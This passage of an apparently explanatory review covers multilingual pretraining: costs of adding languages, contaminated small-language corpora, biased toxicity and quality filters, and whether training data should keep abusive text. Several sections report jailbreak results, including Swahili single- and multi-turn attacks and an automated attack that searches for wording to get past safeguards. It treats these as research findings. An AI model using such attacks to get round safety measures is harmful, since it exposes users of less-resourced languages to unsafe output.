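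Foroutan and colleagues blame that harm mostly on noise. They argue that the smallest languages have the worst text and that temperature sampling gives the model more of it. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by cleaning the text and training again. Their results also suggest another cause. In a separate experiment, models trained on no English still predicted English better when trained on more text in the 25 largest languages, probably because several of those, such as German and French, are closely related to English. Temperature sampling cut the text in those 25 languages from 60 billion tokens to 22 billion as the number of languages grew, so performance on English may have fallen because the models had less text in related languages as well as more noise. Neither explanation accounts for the seven-point gap between the two sampling methods at 25 languages, where the penalty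 on English text was almost identical.

The reverse concern is that adding English makes a model worse at other languages. The effect depends on whether English replaces text in those languages or is added to it. In training runs of 100 billion tokens across 30 languages, performance in the other languages held steady until English made up about 40% of the text, then declined. With the other languages' text fixed at 90 billion tokens and English added on top, their performance did not decline even when English made up 60% of the total. The amount of text in a language mattered much more than its share.

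Foroutan and colleagues also tried introducing the languages in stages, beginning with English or a few large languages. The models ended up about equally good at the other languages regardless of the order.

### How fast must a model grow?

Longpre and colleagues tried to put a price on extra languages. They ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the ones that varied the number of languages:

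*L* = *L*∞ + *A*·*K*^φ/*N*^α + *B*·*K*^ψ/*D*^β

*L* is the average penalty on text in one language. *K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens for each language, so the whole corpus has *K*·*D* tokens. *L*∞ is the part of the penalty that no model could avoid, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty added by having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty added by having too little data. *A*, *B* and the Greek letters are constants researchers estimate from the experiments.

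The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. The positive φ means that a model needs more capacity to handle more languages, which is the curse of multilinguality. The model also needs slightly less text in each language, as the negative ψ shows, because it transfers what it learns from the others.

Now suppose a developer multiplies the number of languages by *r* and wants no language to get worse. The capacity term stays the same if

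*A*·(*rK*)^φ/*N*′^α = *A*·*K*^φ/*N*^α

where *N*′ is the new number of parameters. *A* and *K*^φ cancel, which leaves (*N*′/*N*)^α = *r*^φ, and therefore

*N*′/*N* = *r*^(φ/α) = *r*^(0.11/α)

The same steps for the data term give

*D*′/*D* = *r*^(ψ/β) = *r*^(−0.04/β)

for the tokens per language. Since there are now *r* times as many languages, the whole corpus grows by *r*^(1+ψ/β). A developer could also keep the total penalty constant by letting one term rise and the other fall, but Longpre and colleagues show that holding each term constant is the cheapest way if the original model used its computing efficiently.

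They report that four times as many languages need 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text. Working backwards from those figures, φ/α is about 0.24 and ψ/β about −0.27, which gives the other rows here:

| Languages | Parameters | Tokens per language | Total tokens | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | × 1.18 | × 0.83 | × 1.66 | × 1.96 |
| × 4 | × 1.40 | × 0.69 | × 2.74 | × 3.84 |
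| × 10 | × 1.75 | × 0.53 | × 5.3 | × 9.3 |

The last column multiplies the parameters by the total tokens, because the cost of training is roughly proportional to both. A developer who quadruples the languages therefore pays nearly four times as much to train the model. Training four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would cost about the same, but the developer would then have to store and run all four. The single model is only 40% larger than each of them would be.

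On these figures, the curse is real but mild. If a developer quadruples the number of languages without adding parameters, the capacity term rises by a factor of 4^0.11, or about 16%, which makes the model somewhat worse.

The formula describes an unusually simple case, though. Every language in these experiments got an equal share of the text, the largest mixture had 50 languages, and the formula doesn't account for repetition. So it is of little use for judging Apertus, where most of the 1,811 languages contribute very little text. It also averages over different sets of languages, although the choice of languages affects the result.

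To measure transfer between languages, Longpre and colleagues compared a model trained on one language with a model trained half on that language and half on another. The score is zero if the bilingual model needs twice as many tokens in total to do equally well, positive if it needs fewer and negative if it needs more. Spanish, Portuguese and Catalan help each other, as do Swedish and Norwegian. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. But the average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so some interference is normal. Interference was weaker in larger models. One language can also help another without being helped as much in return, especially if the two are unrelated.

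### What the text in small languages consists of

All of this counts tokens as if they were equally good. For a small language, many of them aren't even in the language.

The first problem is errors by the program that identifies each page's language. Suppose the web has 10 million pages in Italian and 1,000 in Lombard, a related language of northern Italy. A program that recognises every Lombard page and mislabels only one Italian page in a thousand as Lombard will collect 1,000 pages of Lombard and 10,000 of Italian, so 91% of its "Lombard" corpus will be Italian. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that such contamination sometimes exceeds 90% in real corpora. The researchers scored about 1,900 languages and found that roughly a third had contamination above 10%. They then filtered the smaller languages with lists of words that are common in one language and rare in all others. A strict list can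 also delete genuine writing, particularly in English-based pidgins, so they kept a rejected page if its web address contained the language's name or code.

The real data for Lombard is worse than in the invented example. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026) audited Lombard corpora and found that 99% of a sample from one collection was unusable. That collection is listed as having more than 8.5 million Lombard-English sentence pairs. In a sample from CulturaX, a large multilingual web corpus, 93% was boilerplate, nearly all of it bot-written Wikipedia stubs about towns and public transport stops.

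Machine translation is the other main source of bad text. Website owners use it to publish the same page in dozens of languages, and crawlers collect every version. The *MameLoshnLM* paper, on the Yiddish model, examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a web corpus covering 101 languages. Only 42.2% of the pages came from known Yiddish sources. At least 29.8% were machine-translated, and 21.9% were in Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet. If temperature sampling repeats this data 11 times during training, it also repeats the Hebrew and the machine translations 11 times.

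The developers found most of their genuine Yiddish outside the web. More than 12,000 digitised books from the Yiddish Book Center supply 79% of the 915 million words in their corpus. The developers continued training Llama 3.1 8B on this corpus, and the resulting model beat other open models of similar size across their tests. Adding text in German, Hebrew, Polish and Russian, which are related to Yiddish or have influenced it, brought only small and inconsistent gains.

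The most direct evidence that cleaning helps comes from DatologyAI's *ÜberWeb* (2026). Its researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. Cleaning and enriching only the English half improved scores in the other language in 12 of the 13 cases, with an average relative gain of 3.9%. Cleaning and enriching both halves, with methods adapted to each language, raised the average gain to 16.9%. Translated text also helped when the English originals were good, but translations of randomly chosen English pages added very little.

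DatologyAI concludes that many of the losses people attribute to the curse come from correctable faults in the data, not from a lack of capacity. The company sells data curation, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its controlled experiments also used at most two languages per model, so they show that quality matters a great deal but don't rule out that crowding matters too. Nor did it test any language with little text. Hindi, which had the least, had about 25 billion tokens, more than 30 times the Swahili in the corpus that Longpre and colleagues used. A developer can discard half of 25 billion tokens and still have enough, but doing the same to Lombard might leave almost nothing.

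The curse matters little to speakers of small languages, because a good model trained on their language alone is rarely an option. Longpre and colleagues compared training a model from scratch on one language with continuing to train an existing multilingual model on it. Training from scratch gave better results only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Only seven of the 13 languages in *ÜberWeb* have at least 144 billion tokens in FineWeb-2, and Korean and Arabic are not among them. For nearly every language, then, it makes sense to start from a model already trained on other languages. Adding languages could mainly hurt speakers of English and a few other large languages, and the experiments suggest that they lose little.

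### Fluent without the safeguards

Adding a language can also make a model less safe if the model learns to answer in that language before its developer can train it to do so safely. Developers train and test models for safety using datasets of hateful posts, dangerous requests and similar material. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 such datasets to check what each actually contained for Hausa, Swahili and French.

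They found no self-harm or sexual content originally written in Hausa or Swahili. Swahili had translated or adapted examples of both, but Hausa had no self-harm examples, even in translation. People often discuss these subjects through idioms and euphemisms that a translation from English won't contain.

Some of the existing material is poor or hard to get. One project translated English safety policies and conversations into Swahili and Hausa and set a minimum quality score of 70. The Swahili policies scored 93.3 and the Hausa policies 66.4, but the project released both. Another project describes a dataset of 986 Hausa prompts but offers only 300 for download. Four supposedly separate Swahili datasets draw on the same pool of tweets, so a developer who tests a model on two of them may be testing it twice on the same text.

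These gaps depend partly on what local researchers have had a reason and the funding to study, not just on how much text exists in each language. Swahili has original data on political misinformation because researchers collected it around an election, while French has only translated data.

It is harder to establish whether the gaps make models more dangerous. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which a model gave unsafe answers to about 83% of Swahili jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. A 2026 retest found that developers had largely fixed the problem for single prompts, but attacks spread over several turns still succeeded in roughly 42% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and the language. This fits the audit's finding that the only multi-turn safety data in Hausa and Swahili was almost entirely machine-made. But nobody has shown that better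 data would close the gap, and a single person made each of the audit's severity judgements.

### A coalition for 3.4 billion people

In September 2026, 60 organisations promised to work together on the shortage of language data. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and the OpenAI Foundation among the signatories, along with the World Bank, Unicef and African groups such as Masakhane and Lelapa AI. They want the estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages AI models now serve poorly to be able to use AI tools "in their own language and voice" within five years.

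The signatories plan to build shared data under open licences, develop benchmarks that measure real progress, turn the data into tools that any developer can use, and protect privacy, consent and data sovereignty. They expect to spend the first year working out how to organise and govern the coalition, and the announcement does not include a budget. Some related work has already begun. Microsoft describes 26 projects selected through its LINGUA Africa programme, covering more than 50 African languages, including Hausa and Swahili.

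Benchmarks may matter as much as data, because developers already claim to cover many languages. The Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World’s Languages* notes that Meta claims speech recognition in 1,600 languages, but that such figures haven't led to reliable service in local communities, where AI has mistranslated medical and farming advice. The Coalition on Digital Impact's *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* says that a system can translate a language without representing the knowledge and culture of the people who speak it.

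The coalition's promises of open licences and data sovereignty will sometimes conflict. Lelapa AI's Esethu licence, for example, isn't open. The coalition will have to decide whether to accept data under such licences into its shared collection, or to require communities that want to be included to let everyone use their recordings for free.

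## Whose writing do ordinary filters remove?

Filtering can remove a community's text from a web crawl before it reaches the model. Researchers at Google built C4 from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, whose English pages held 1.4 trillion tokens. Filtering left 156 billion of those tokens, about 11%. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) reported these figures in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* and also published versions of C4 with some of the filters switched off.

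Much of what filters remove is junk, such as menus, privacy policies, spam and stray computer code. But developers rely on quick automatic rules, which also remove text nobody meant to exclude. These mistakes affect some groups' writing more than others'.

### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. C4's makers deleted every page that contained a word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". This rule ignores context, so it removes sex education pages along with pornography.

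The list also removes long documents more often than short ones. It removed 30 million of the 395 million pages that had passed C4's other rules, or 8%, but those pages held 21% of the tokens. On average they were more than three times as long as the pages that stayed. If each word in a text independently has a chance *q* of being on the list, a text of *n* words passes with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. When *q* is one in 10,000, a 300-word product description passes 97% of the time and a 30,000-word novella only 5%. Listed words aren't spread randomly like this in real writing, but a longer text still has more chances to contain one.

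Dodge and colleagues were among the first to examine what such a blocklist had removed. Only 31% of the removed documents they sampled were largely sexual. Among mentions of different identities, the list was most likely to remove those of sexual orientations, and it also removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American English.

Some developers block web addresses instead of words. OSCAR's developers used a list of about 3.7 million adult addresses, compiled mainly for school internet filters, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). The list also includes some social networks, because their users can post adult material. Anyone who deletes text using such a list also loses everything else those users wrote there.

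A toxicity classifier is meant to be more discerning. People label thousands of comments as toxic or harmless, and a program learns which words and phrases predict the label. It then estimates the probability that each new sentence is toxic, and the developer removes any sentence above a threshold such as 0.8.

The program learns which words tend to appear in comments labelled toxic. Suppose 10% of labelled comments are toxic, but 50% of those containing the word "gay" are, because bullies use it as an insult. The program will treat the word as a sign of toxicity and give a harmless sentence about a gay couple a higher toxicity score than the same sentence about a straight one. The people who label the comments can make similar mistakes. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which classifiers reproduced their annotators' stereotypes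 and misread slurs that queer speakers had reclaimed for use among themselves.

### Quality classifiers and language identification

A quality classifier scores each page by its resemblance to text the developer already trusts. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 is a well-known example. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from OpenAI's description:

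1. Collect 240 million words of trusted text, in equal parts from Wikipedia, Books3 and OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.
2. Collect 240 million words of random Common Crawl pages for contrast.
3. Train a program to tell the two apart by their words and short phrases.
4. Score each new page by the probability that it belongs with the trusted text.

None of these steps checks whether a page is accurate or well written. The rebuilt filter sorted 92% of unseen documents correctly, but it sorted them by their resemblance to an encyclopedia, a published book or a popular web page. The trusted sources are narrow. In OpenWebText, 1% of the websites supply 75% of the documents, and the largest are British and American news outlets.

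To find out whose writing this filter favours, Gururangan and colleagues ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Newspapers from larger schools, in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas, tended to score higher. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and articles written in the first or second person scored about five points lower. The scores didn't correspond to ratings of news sources' factual reliability or to literary awards.

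The newspapers aren't a random sample, since they all used the same website template, and student articles are odd training data. But the result shows that "quality" in this sense reflects a good deal of social background.

The same design causes a different problem in Somali. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes a filter that checks how many of a page's five-character sequences also occur in Wikipedia articles. The filter gives lower scores to news reports full of Somali names, even though one would want a Somali language model to be trained on those names.

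Language identification comes before most of these steps. C4 kept a page only if a program gave it at least a 99% probability of being in English. Pages that switch between English and Spanish, or spell words as they sound in a local dialect, can easily fall below that threshold. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used people's descriptions of themselves on their own websites to study whose pages English filters remove. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) concludes from this work that language filters can exclude people who speak non-standard varieties of English. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still lists unreliable language identification, along with quality and toxicity filters, among the reasons that minority dialects drop out of training data.

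### African American English in the corpora

The best-studied case is African American English, a variety with its own grammar. Its speakers can leave out "is", as in "he at home", or use "be" for a habit, as in "he be driving". In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched for it in 12 mostly English corpora with a classifier that labels text by dialect.

C4's word list removed 37% of the pages that a classifier labeled as African American English, compared with 8% of all pages. The classifier labeled 447,032 such pages in the version of C4 without the word list and 280,604 in the version with it.

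But the classifier's labels are rough. When three native speakers checked a sample of the pages, they found recognisable features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so some of that 37% was probably spam.

Deas and colleagues also ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages in African American English and in the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen gave the pages in African American English lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as part of their reference text, which is surprising because Wikipedia is formal. Average scores don't determine how many pages a developer would lose, though, because that depends on the threshold for removing a page.

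Strict filters appear to remove a disproportionate amount of African American English. Its share of pages falls thirtyfold, from about 0.03% in FineWeb to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset.

Switching the filters off wouldn't give a fair picture of these speakers either. Even after filtering by C4's word list, the annotators judged 29% of the remaining text in the dialect inappropriate for a model to produce, and about a quarter of it stereotyped. They thought roughly half probably didn't come from a native speaker. Some of it came from corporate social media accounts imitating the dialect to sell things.

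It is harder to say how much all this affects finished models. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested recent models on the same mathematics, logic and planning problems in standard and African American English. Models from every family tested, including GPT-5.5, did worse on the African American English versions. One possible cause was the tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for the model to process, because it splits dialect spellings into more pieces. But when Yang split the text into single characters for nine models, the gap widened in five and narrowed in four.

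Yang also measured how each text would change a model's parameters in training. Two texts with the same content in different dialects pushed the parameters in less similar directions than two unrelated texts in standard English. A shortage of dialect text in the training data could well be part of the reason, but Yang compared existing models without varying their training data, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from filters.

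### What 55 technical reports disclose

Outsiders can only study filters that developers describe. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on English language models and datasets and found eight ways of keeping harmful text out. Besides word lists, address lists, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers, developers have:

- trained only on trusted sources, as Google did for BERT, an early model that used Wikipedia and a collection of books
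- started from pages that people had recommended, such as those with enough votes on Reddit
- involved people in the selection, as BigScience did for ROOTS
- referred to an internal safety policy.

Developers have become less open about how they filter out harmful text. The first of these models had no such filters. A second generation, including C4, came with published filters, and C4's developers also released unfiltered text. More recent reports tend to describe their filters vaguely or not at all. Google's report on its Gemma models mentions heuristics and classifiers without identifying them, and Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of filters against harmful text in the reports on Claude and DeepSeek-V3. They think interest has moved to post-training.

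They then tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents and 128,000 mentions of people listed in Wikidata. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
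|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality, compared with Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality, compared with OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

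The word lists and toxicity classifiers usually remove women at higher rates than men. Their makers intended some of this, since the most common occupation among the Western women removed was pornographic actor. The table also counts people whom others write about, so a woman can count as removed when a filter drops a gossip page that names her, even though she didn't write it.

The quality classifiers remove far more text than the lists of rude words do, and they remove more writing by men than by women. They also don't work as a safety measure. The Wikipedia version kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of the ones that other filters had flagged as harmful. Because quality classifiers remove so much more text, their effects on a corpus probably deserve more attention than those of word lists.

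### The 2026 audit

In June 2026 Stranisci and colleagues published a larger audit. They tested four filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or region of origin. They also tested three guardrail models, which check a chatbot's inputs and outputs while people are using it. HateBERT, the one filter not described so far, is a classifier trained on posts from abusive Reddit communities. These are the percentages of sentences that each system flagged:

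| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
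| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

The audit concludes that all the systems flag marginalised groups too often. Its figures mostly support this for the guardrails, but among the four filters, only the C4 word list flagged transgender people much more often than cisgender people. Hatebase flagged transgender people less often because the slurs it lists target other groups.

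Stranisci and colleagues calculated these shares among 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they don't measure how much text would be removed from a crawl. Calculating them this way can also create a gap between groups where none exists. Suppose a crawl contains 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the word list flags 100 in each set. If the other filters flag 30 further sentences about the first group and 106 about the second, the list's share of the flagged sentences is 100 ÷ 130, or 77%, for the first group and 100 ÷ 206, or 49%, for the second, even though the list removed 1% of the sentences about each.

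The published rates don't quite fit this description either. If every sentence was flagged by at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates should add up to at least 100% for each group, but for cisgender people they add up to 77%. Perhaps the team used one threshold to select the sentences and another to calculate the rates. Until someone clears this up, the direction of the differences is more reliable than their size.

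The extreme result for Central America rests on at least 445 sentences. The audit says only that each region it analysed had at least 50, but no sample smaller than 445 could produce rates that round to both 0.2% for Hatebase and 0.4% for HateBERT. The sentences may not be very independent of one another, though. A list of sexual words catches 99% of the mentions of the region, while a general toxicity classifier catches 8%, and a likely explanation is that a few pornographic or escort sites repeat similar text. If so, the 99% figure reflects how those sites use words like "Mexican" more than how filters treat ordinary writing from Mexico or Guatemala. Counting the websites the sentences came from would show whether this explanation is right.

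Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence that Dolma's classifier had flagged as toxic explains how doctors examine a wart.

That is a lot of disagreement, but the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the filters' error rate on a whole crawl could be quite different. The students' standards were also generous. One wanted to keep an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because sex workers might feel unrepresented without it, though many people who care about inclusion would remove it. The two students agreed 85% of the time, but they kept most sentences, so they would often have agreed by chance.

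### Why developers filter anyway

Developers filter because unsorted web text trains worse models. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of French and English models from the French research institute Inria. To test filtering, the team trained four models with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 50 billion tokens of English web text. One got text without a quality filter, two got text that the team's own classifier had rated highly, and one got FineWeb-Edu. The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on the top tenth by the team's classifier did best across five standard tests. Even the text without a quality filter had been through basic cleaning and deduplication, so a model trained on a raw crawl would presumably have done even worse.

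Standard tests can make a filter look better than it is, however. Test questions often leak onto the web, and a model trained on a question and its answer has an unfair advantage. Godey and colleagues hid 35 questions from three tests, with their answers, among 99,965 ordinary web pages and had four quality classifiers rank everything. The classifier behind the training data for OLMo 2, an open American model, put all 25 questions from two of the tests in its top 5%. A developer who kept only that 5% would keep all 25 of those questions in a corpus one-twentieth the size, making their share of it 20 times larger.

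This happens because that classifier learned to recognise answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and exam questions with worked answers resemble both. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which rates educational value, also ranked them high. By a rough count, 24% of the questions in the MMLU test appear word for word in OLMo 2's training data, compared with 1% for the first OLMo, whose makers used a different classifier.

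So some of the apparent benefit of filtering may come from leaked answers. Probably not all of it does, because the Inria team's own classifier did not noticeably favour the hidden questions, and one of the two best small models was still trained on text it selected. But developers who choose filters by test scores will tend to pick those that favour exam-like text, and exams contain very little African American English.

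### Which remedies have researchers tested?

In their audit, Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers publish, with every word list, how often it flags different groups, and consult those groups about how a corpus represents them. These are still proposals, but other researchers have tried more limited changes and measured some of the effects.

Dropping the word list is the simplest option. In C4, this raises the share of pages labelled African American English from 0.07% to 0.11%, but Deas and colleagues' annotators found more inappropriate and stereotyped text in the version without the list. How such text affects a model trained on it is a separate question.

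A developer can also change the criteria a quality classifier uses. Godey and colleagues asked a large language model to rate 500,000 pages on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness, then trained a small, fast classifier to imitate its ratings. Another language model tended to rate the writing of the resulting Gaperon models above that of comparable models. The Gaperon models scored lower than most of their rivals on standard tests, although the team can't rule out causes other than the classifier. The team didn't check whose writing the new classifier removes, and a criterion like "grammar" could easily count against dialects.

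The reference text also affects how much a filter removes. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the classifier that used Wikipedia removed less than half as much as the one that used OpenWebText, for all four groups. Two other Wikipedia-based filters favoured African American English. Together, these results are some evidence that a formal reference can do less harm than a popular one, though using Wikipedia doesn't help the Somali journalists whose subjects aren't in it.

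Developers can test a filter on different dialects before using it, as the Dolma team did with its toxicity classifier. They can also let speakers of each language set the filter's cutoffs, as BigScience did for ROOTS.

All of these affect only text that a crawler has already found. Most of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested gave higher scores to transcripts of ordinary African American conversation than to tweets or hip hop lyrics, so a corpus could include such speech without much change to the filters. But few such transcripts are online, so someone would have to record the conversations. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more of this language without the speakers' consent could put their privacy at risk.

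## Should a corpus contain abusive text and dangerous knowledge?

Even if a filter never mistook a dialect for an insult, developers would still face the harder question of whether a model is better when its training data excludes text that really is abusive or could help a person cause serious harm.

Many developers act as if a corpus should contain neither. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes using automated filters to remove harmful and sexual text from the model's pretraining corpus. Experiments support this practice much better for dangerous knowledge than for abuse. A model trained on less abusive text produces less of it at first, but is also harder to correct. Removing almost all text about a scientific subject reduces a model's knowledge of it, and that effect is harder to undo than a refusal added in post-training.

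### Training a model on 4chan

Doubts about removing abusive text date back at least to 2023, when Longpre and colleagues studied toxicity filters in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. According to the summary in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models trained on the filtered text were worse at identifying toxic text and at answering questions in most subjects. Developers therefore seem to face a choice between a model that produces abuse and one that is less capable.

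Li and colleagues suspected that the dilemma came from looking only at base models. Few people use a base model directly, so its behavior after its developer has tried to correct it matters more. They trained a series of models with the design of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on text from C4, which its makers had already cleaned with a word list, and 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist and obscene posts. Every run used the same amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, so a bad result couldn't come from having less clean text. 4chan supplied between 0% and 25% of the mixture.

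The base models grew more abusive as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose to 20%. They also got steadily better at telling toxic statements from harmless ones, and a moderate amount of 4chan text raised their MMLU scores.

Li and colleagues then tried to correct the models, mainly by steering. They found the direction in a model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text, and pushed the activity away from the toxic side while the model was writing. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10% 4chan. Perspective, a classifier that makes its own errors about particular groups, scored toxicity from 0 to 100. ToxiGen contains statements about minorities, and RealToxicityPrompts contains unfinished sentences that tend to provoke abuse. The last column shows the average penalty on ordinary web text, and a higher number means steering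 has damaged the model's general ability.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
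| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

On ToxiGen, weak steering made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the clean one, with a much smaller penalty. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model had almost no advantage at a similar penalty, since medium steering left it about as toxic as strong steering left the clean model. Strong steering of the 4chan model raised the penalty by 0.61, which means that the model typically gave the correct next token only about 54% of the probability it gave before.

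Most developers use methods such as training on preferences between answers instead of steering models this way, and the 4chan text helped there too. After preference training, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen, hardly better than with no correction, while the model with 10% 4chan scored 27.5. On RealToxicityPrompts, they scored 29.7 and 13.0 respectively. Training on example answers alone made much less difference, with ToxiGen scores of 39.3 for the clean model and 37.6 for the other.

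When 4chan made up more than about 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again, though they were still less toxic than the steered clean model. Li and colleagues don't recommend 10% as a general rule, since they found that figure using one small model and one amount of data.

They also tried an automated attack that searches for wording to get around a model's safeguards. Under strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. The difference of 15 prompts could well be due to chance.

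It is less clear whether the abuse itself helped. 4chan posts are also informal conversation, which C4 has less of, and the experiment had no comparison model trained on a politer forum. The argument also depends on someone correcting the model, because anyone who downloads the base model, or runs it without the steering, gets the more abusive version.

### Why rare ideas are hard to isolate

Li and colleagues explain their result through the way a model stores ideas. On a widely held theory, each feature of a text, such as being abusive or being about medicine, corresponds to a direction in the model's internal space. A model has to represent more features than its space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles and some of them overlap. The paper calls this entanglement and measures it as

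entanglement of feature *i* = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other features *j*

where *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are directions of length 1. The value is 0 if a feature's direction is at right angles to every other, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another.

Entanglement matters because pushing a model away from one feature also pushes it away from features that overlap with it. Suppose the feature closest to abuse is medical vocabulary, with an overlap of 0.8. Pushing the model's activity one unit away from abuse also pushes it 0.8 units away from medical vocabulary, so a politer model will be worse at medicine. If the overlap is 0.2, the same push does a quarter of the damage.

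To see how training data affects the overlap, the researchers built a tiny model with only four dimensions and trained it on 12 artificial features. Even a perfectly even arrangement would leave some overlap. The lowest possible value for the largest overlap is

√((12 − 4) ÷ ((12 − 1) × 4)) ≈ 0.43

and in practice the features averaged around 0.8. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added examples of them, their entanglement fell sharply towards the average. If abuse is similarly rare in a filtered corpus, a model may store it in a direction that it mostly uses for something else.

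The evidence from the language models themselves is more indirect. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head, a component that relates words to one another. Probes on the model with 25% 4chan data were more accurate, but only by about one percentage point on average. The improvement was larger among the heads with the most accurate probes, the ones that steering acts on. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that lower entanglement caused the better correction.

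### Rewriting abuse instead of deleting it

If the benefit comes from knowing what abuse is, a model might get it from text that describes abuse and explains what is wrong with it. Maini and colleagues took this approach in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), and some of the same researchers followed it up in 2026. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, describe three ways of treating harmful documents:

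- A language model rewrites the document to keep its useful facts and add an explanation of the risks.
- For the most harmful documents, it writes a conversation in which someone makes a dangerous request and the assistant declines and explains why.
- A program scatters a special warning marker through harmful text, so that the model learns to expect the marker where harm is likely. While the finished model is writing, another program can then drop any continuation that makes the marker probable.

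Maini and colleagues applied these treatments from the beginning of pretraining. Sam and colleagues asked whether a model should learn ordinary language first, as children usually learn to read before they learn about wars. They trained four models with 1.7 billion parameters each on 600 billion tokens. One got the treated text from the start. Two began with only safe text and switched to the treated mixture after 20% or 60% of the training. The fourth got only safe text, which is equivalent to filtering.

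When generating text in the usual way, the base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to comply with harmful prompts. The models that switched after 20% or 60% did best. After further training on school mathematics, which can weaken a model's refusals even though the subject is harmless, starting at 0% or 20% worked best. With the program that checks for the warning marker, starting immediately worked best. Starting early also made models more likely to answer harmless requests.

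Treated text also seems to preserve some knowledge. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the model trained on treated text from the start scored 12.7%, while the model trained only on safe text scored 6.0%. Their averages over seven tests were much closer, at 37.2% and 36.1%.

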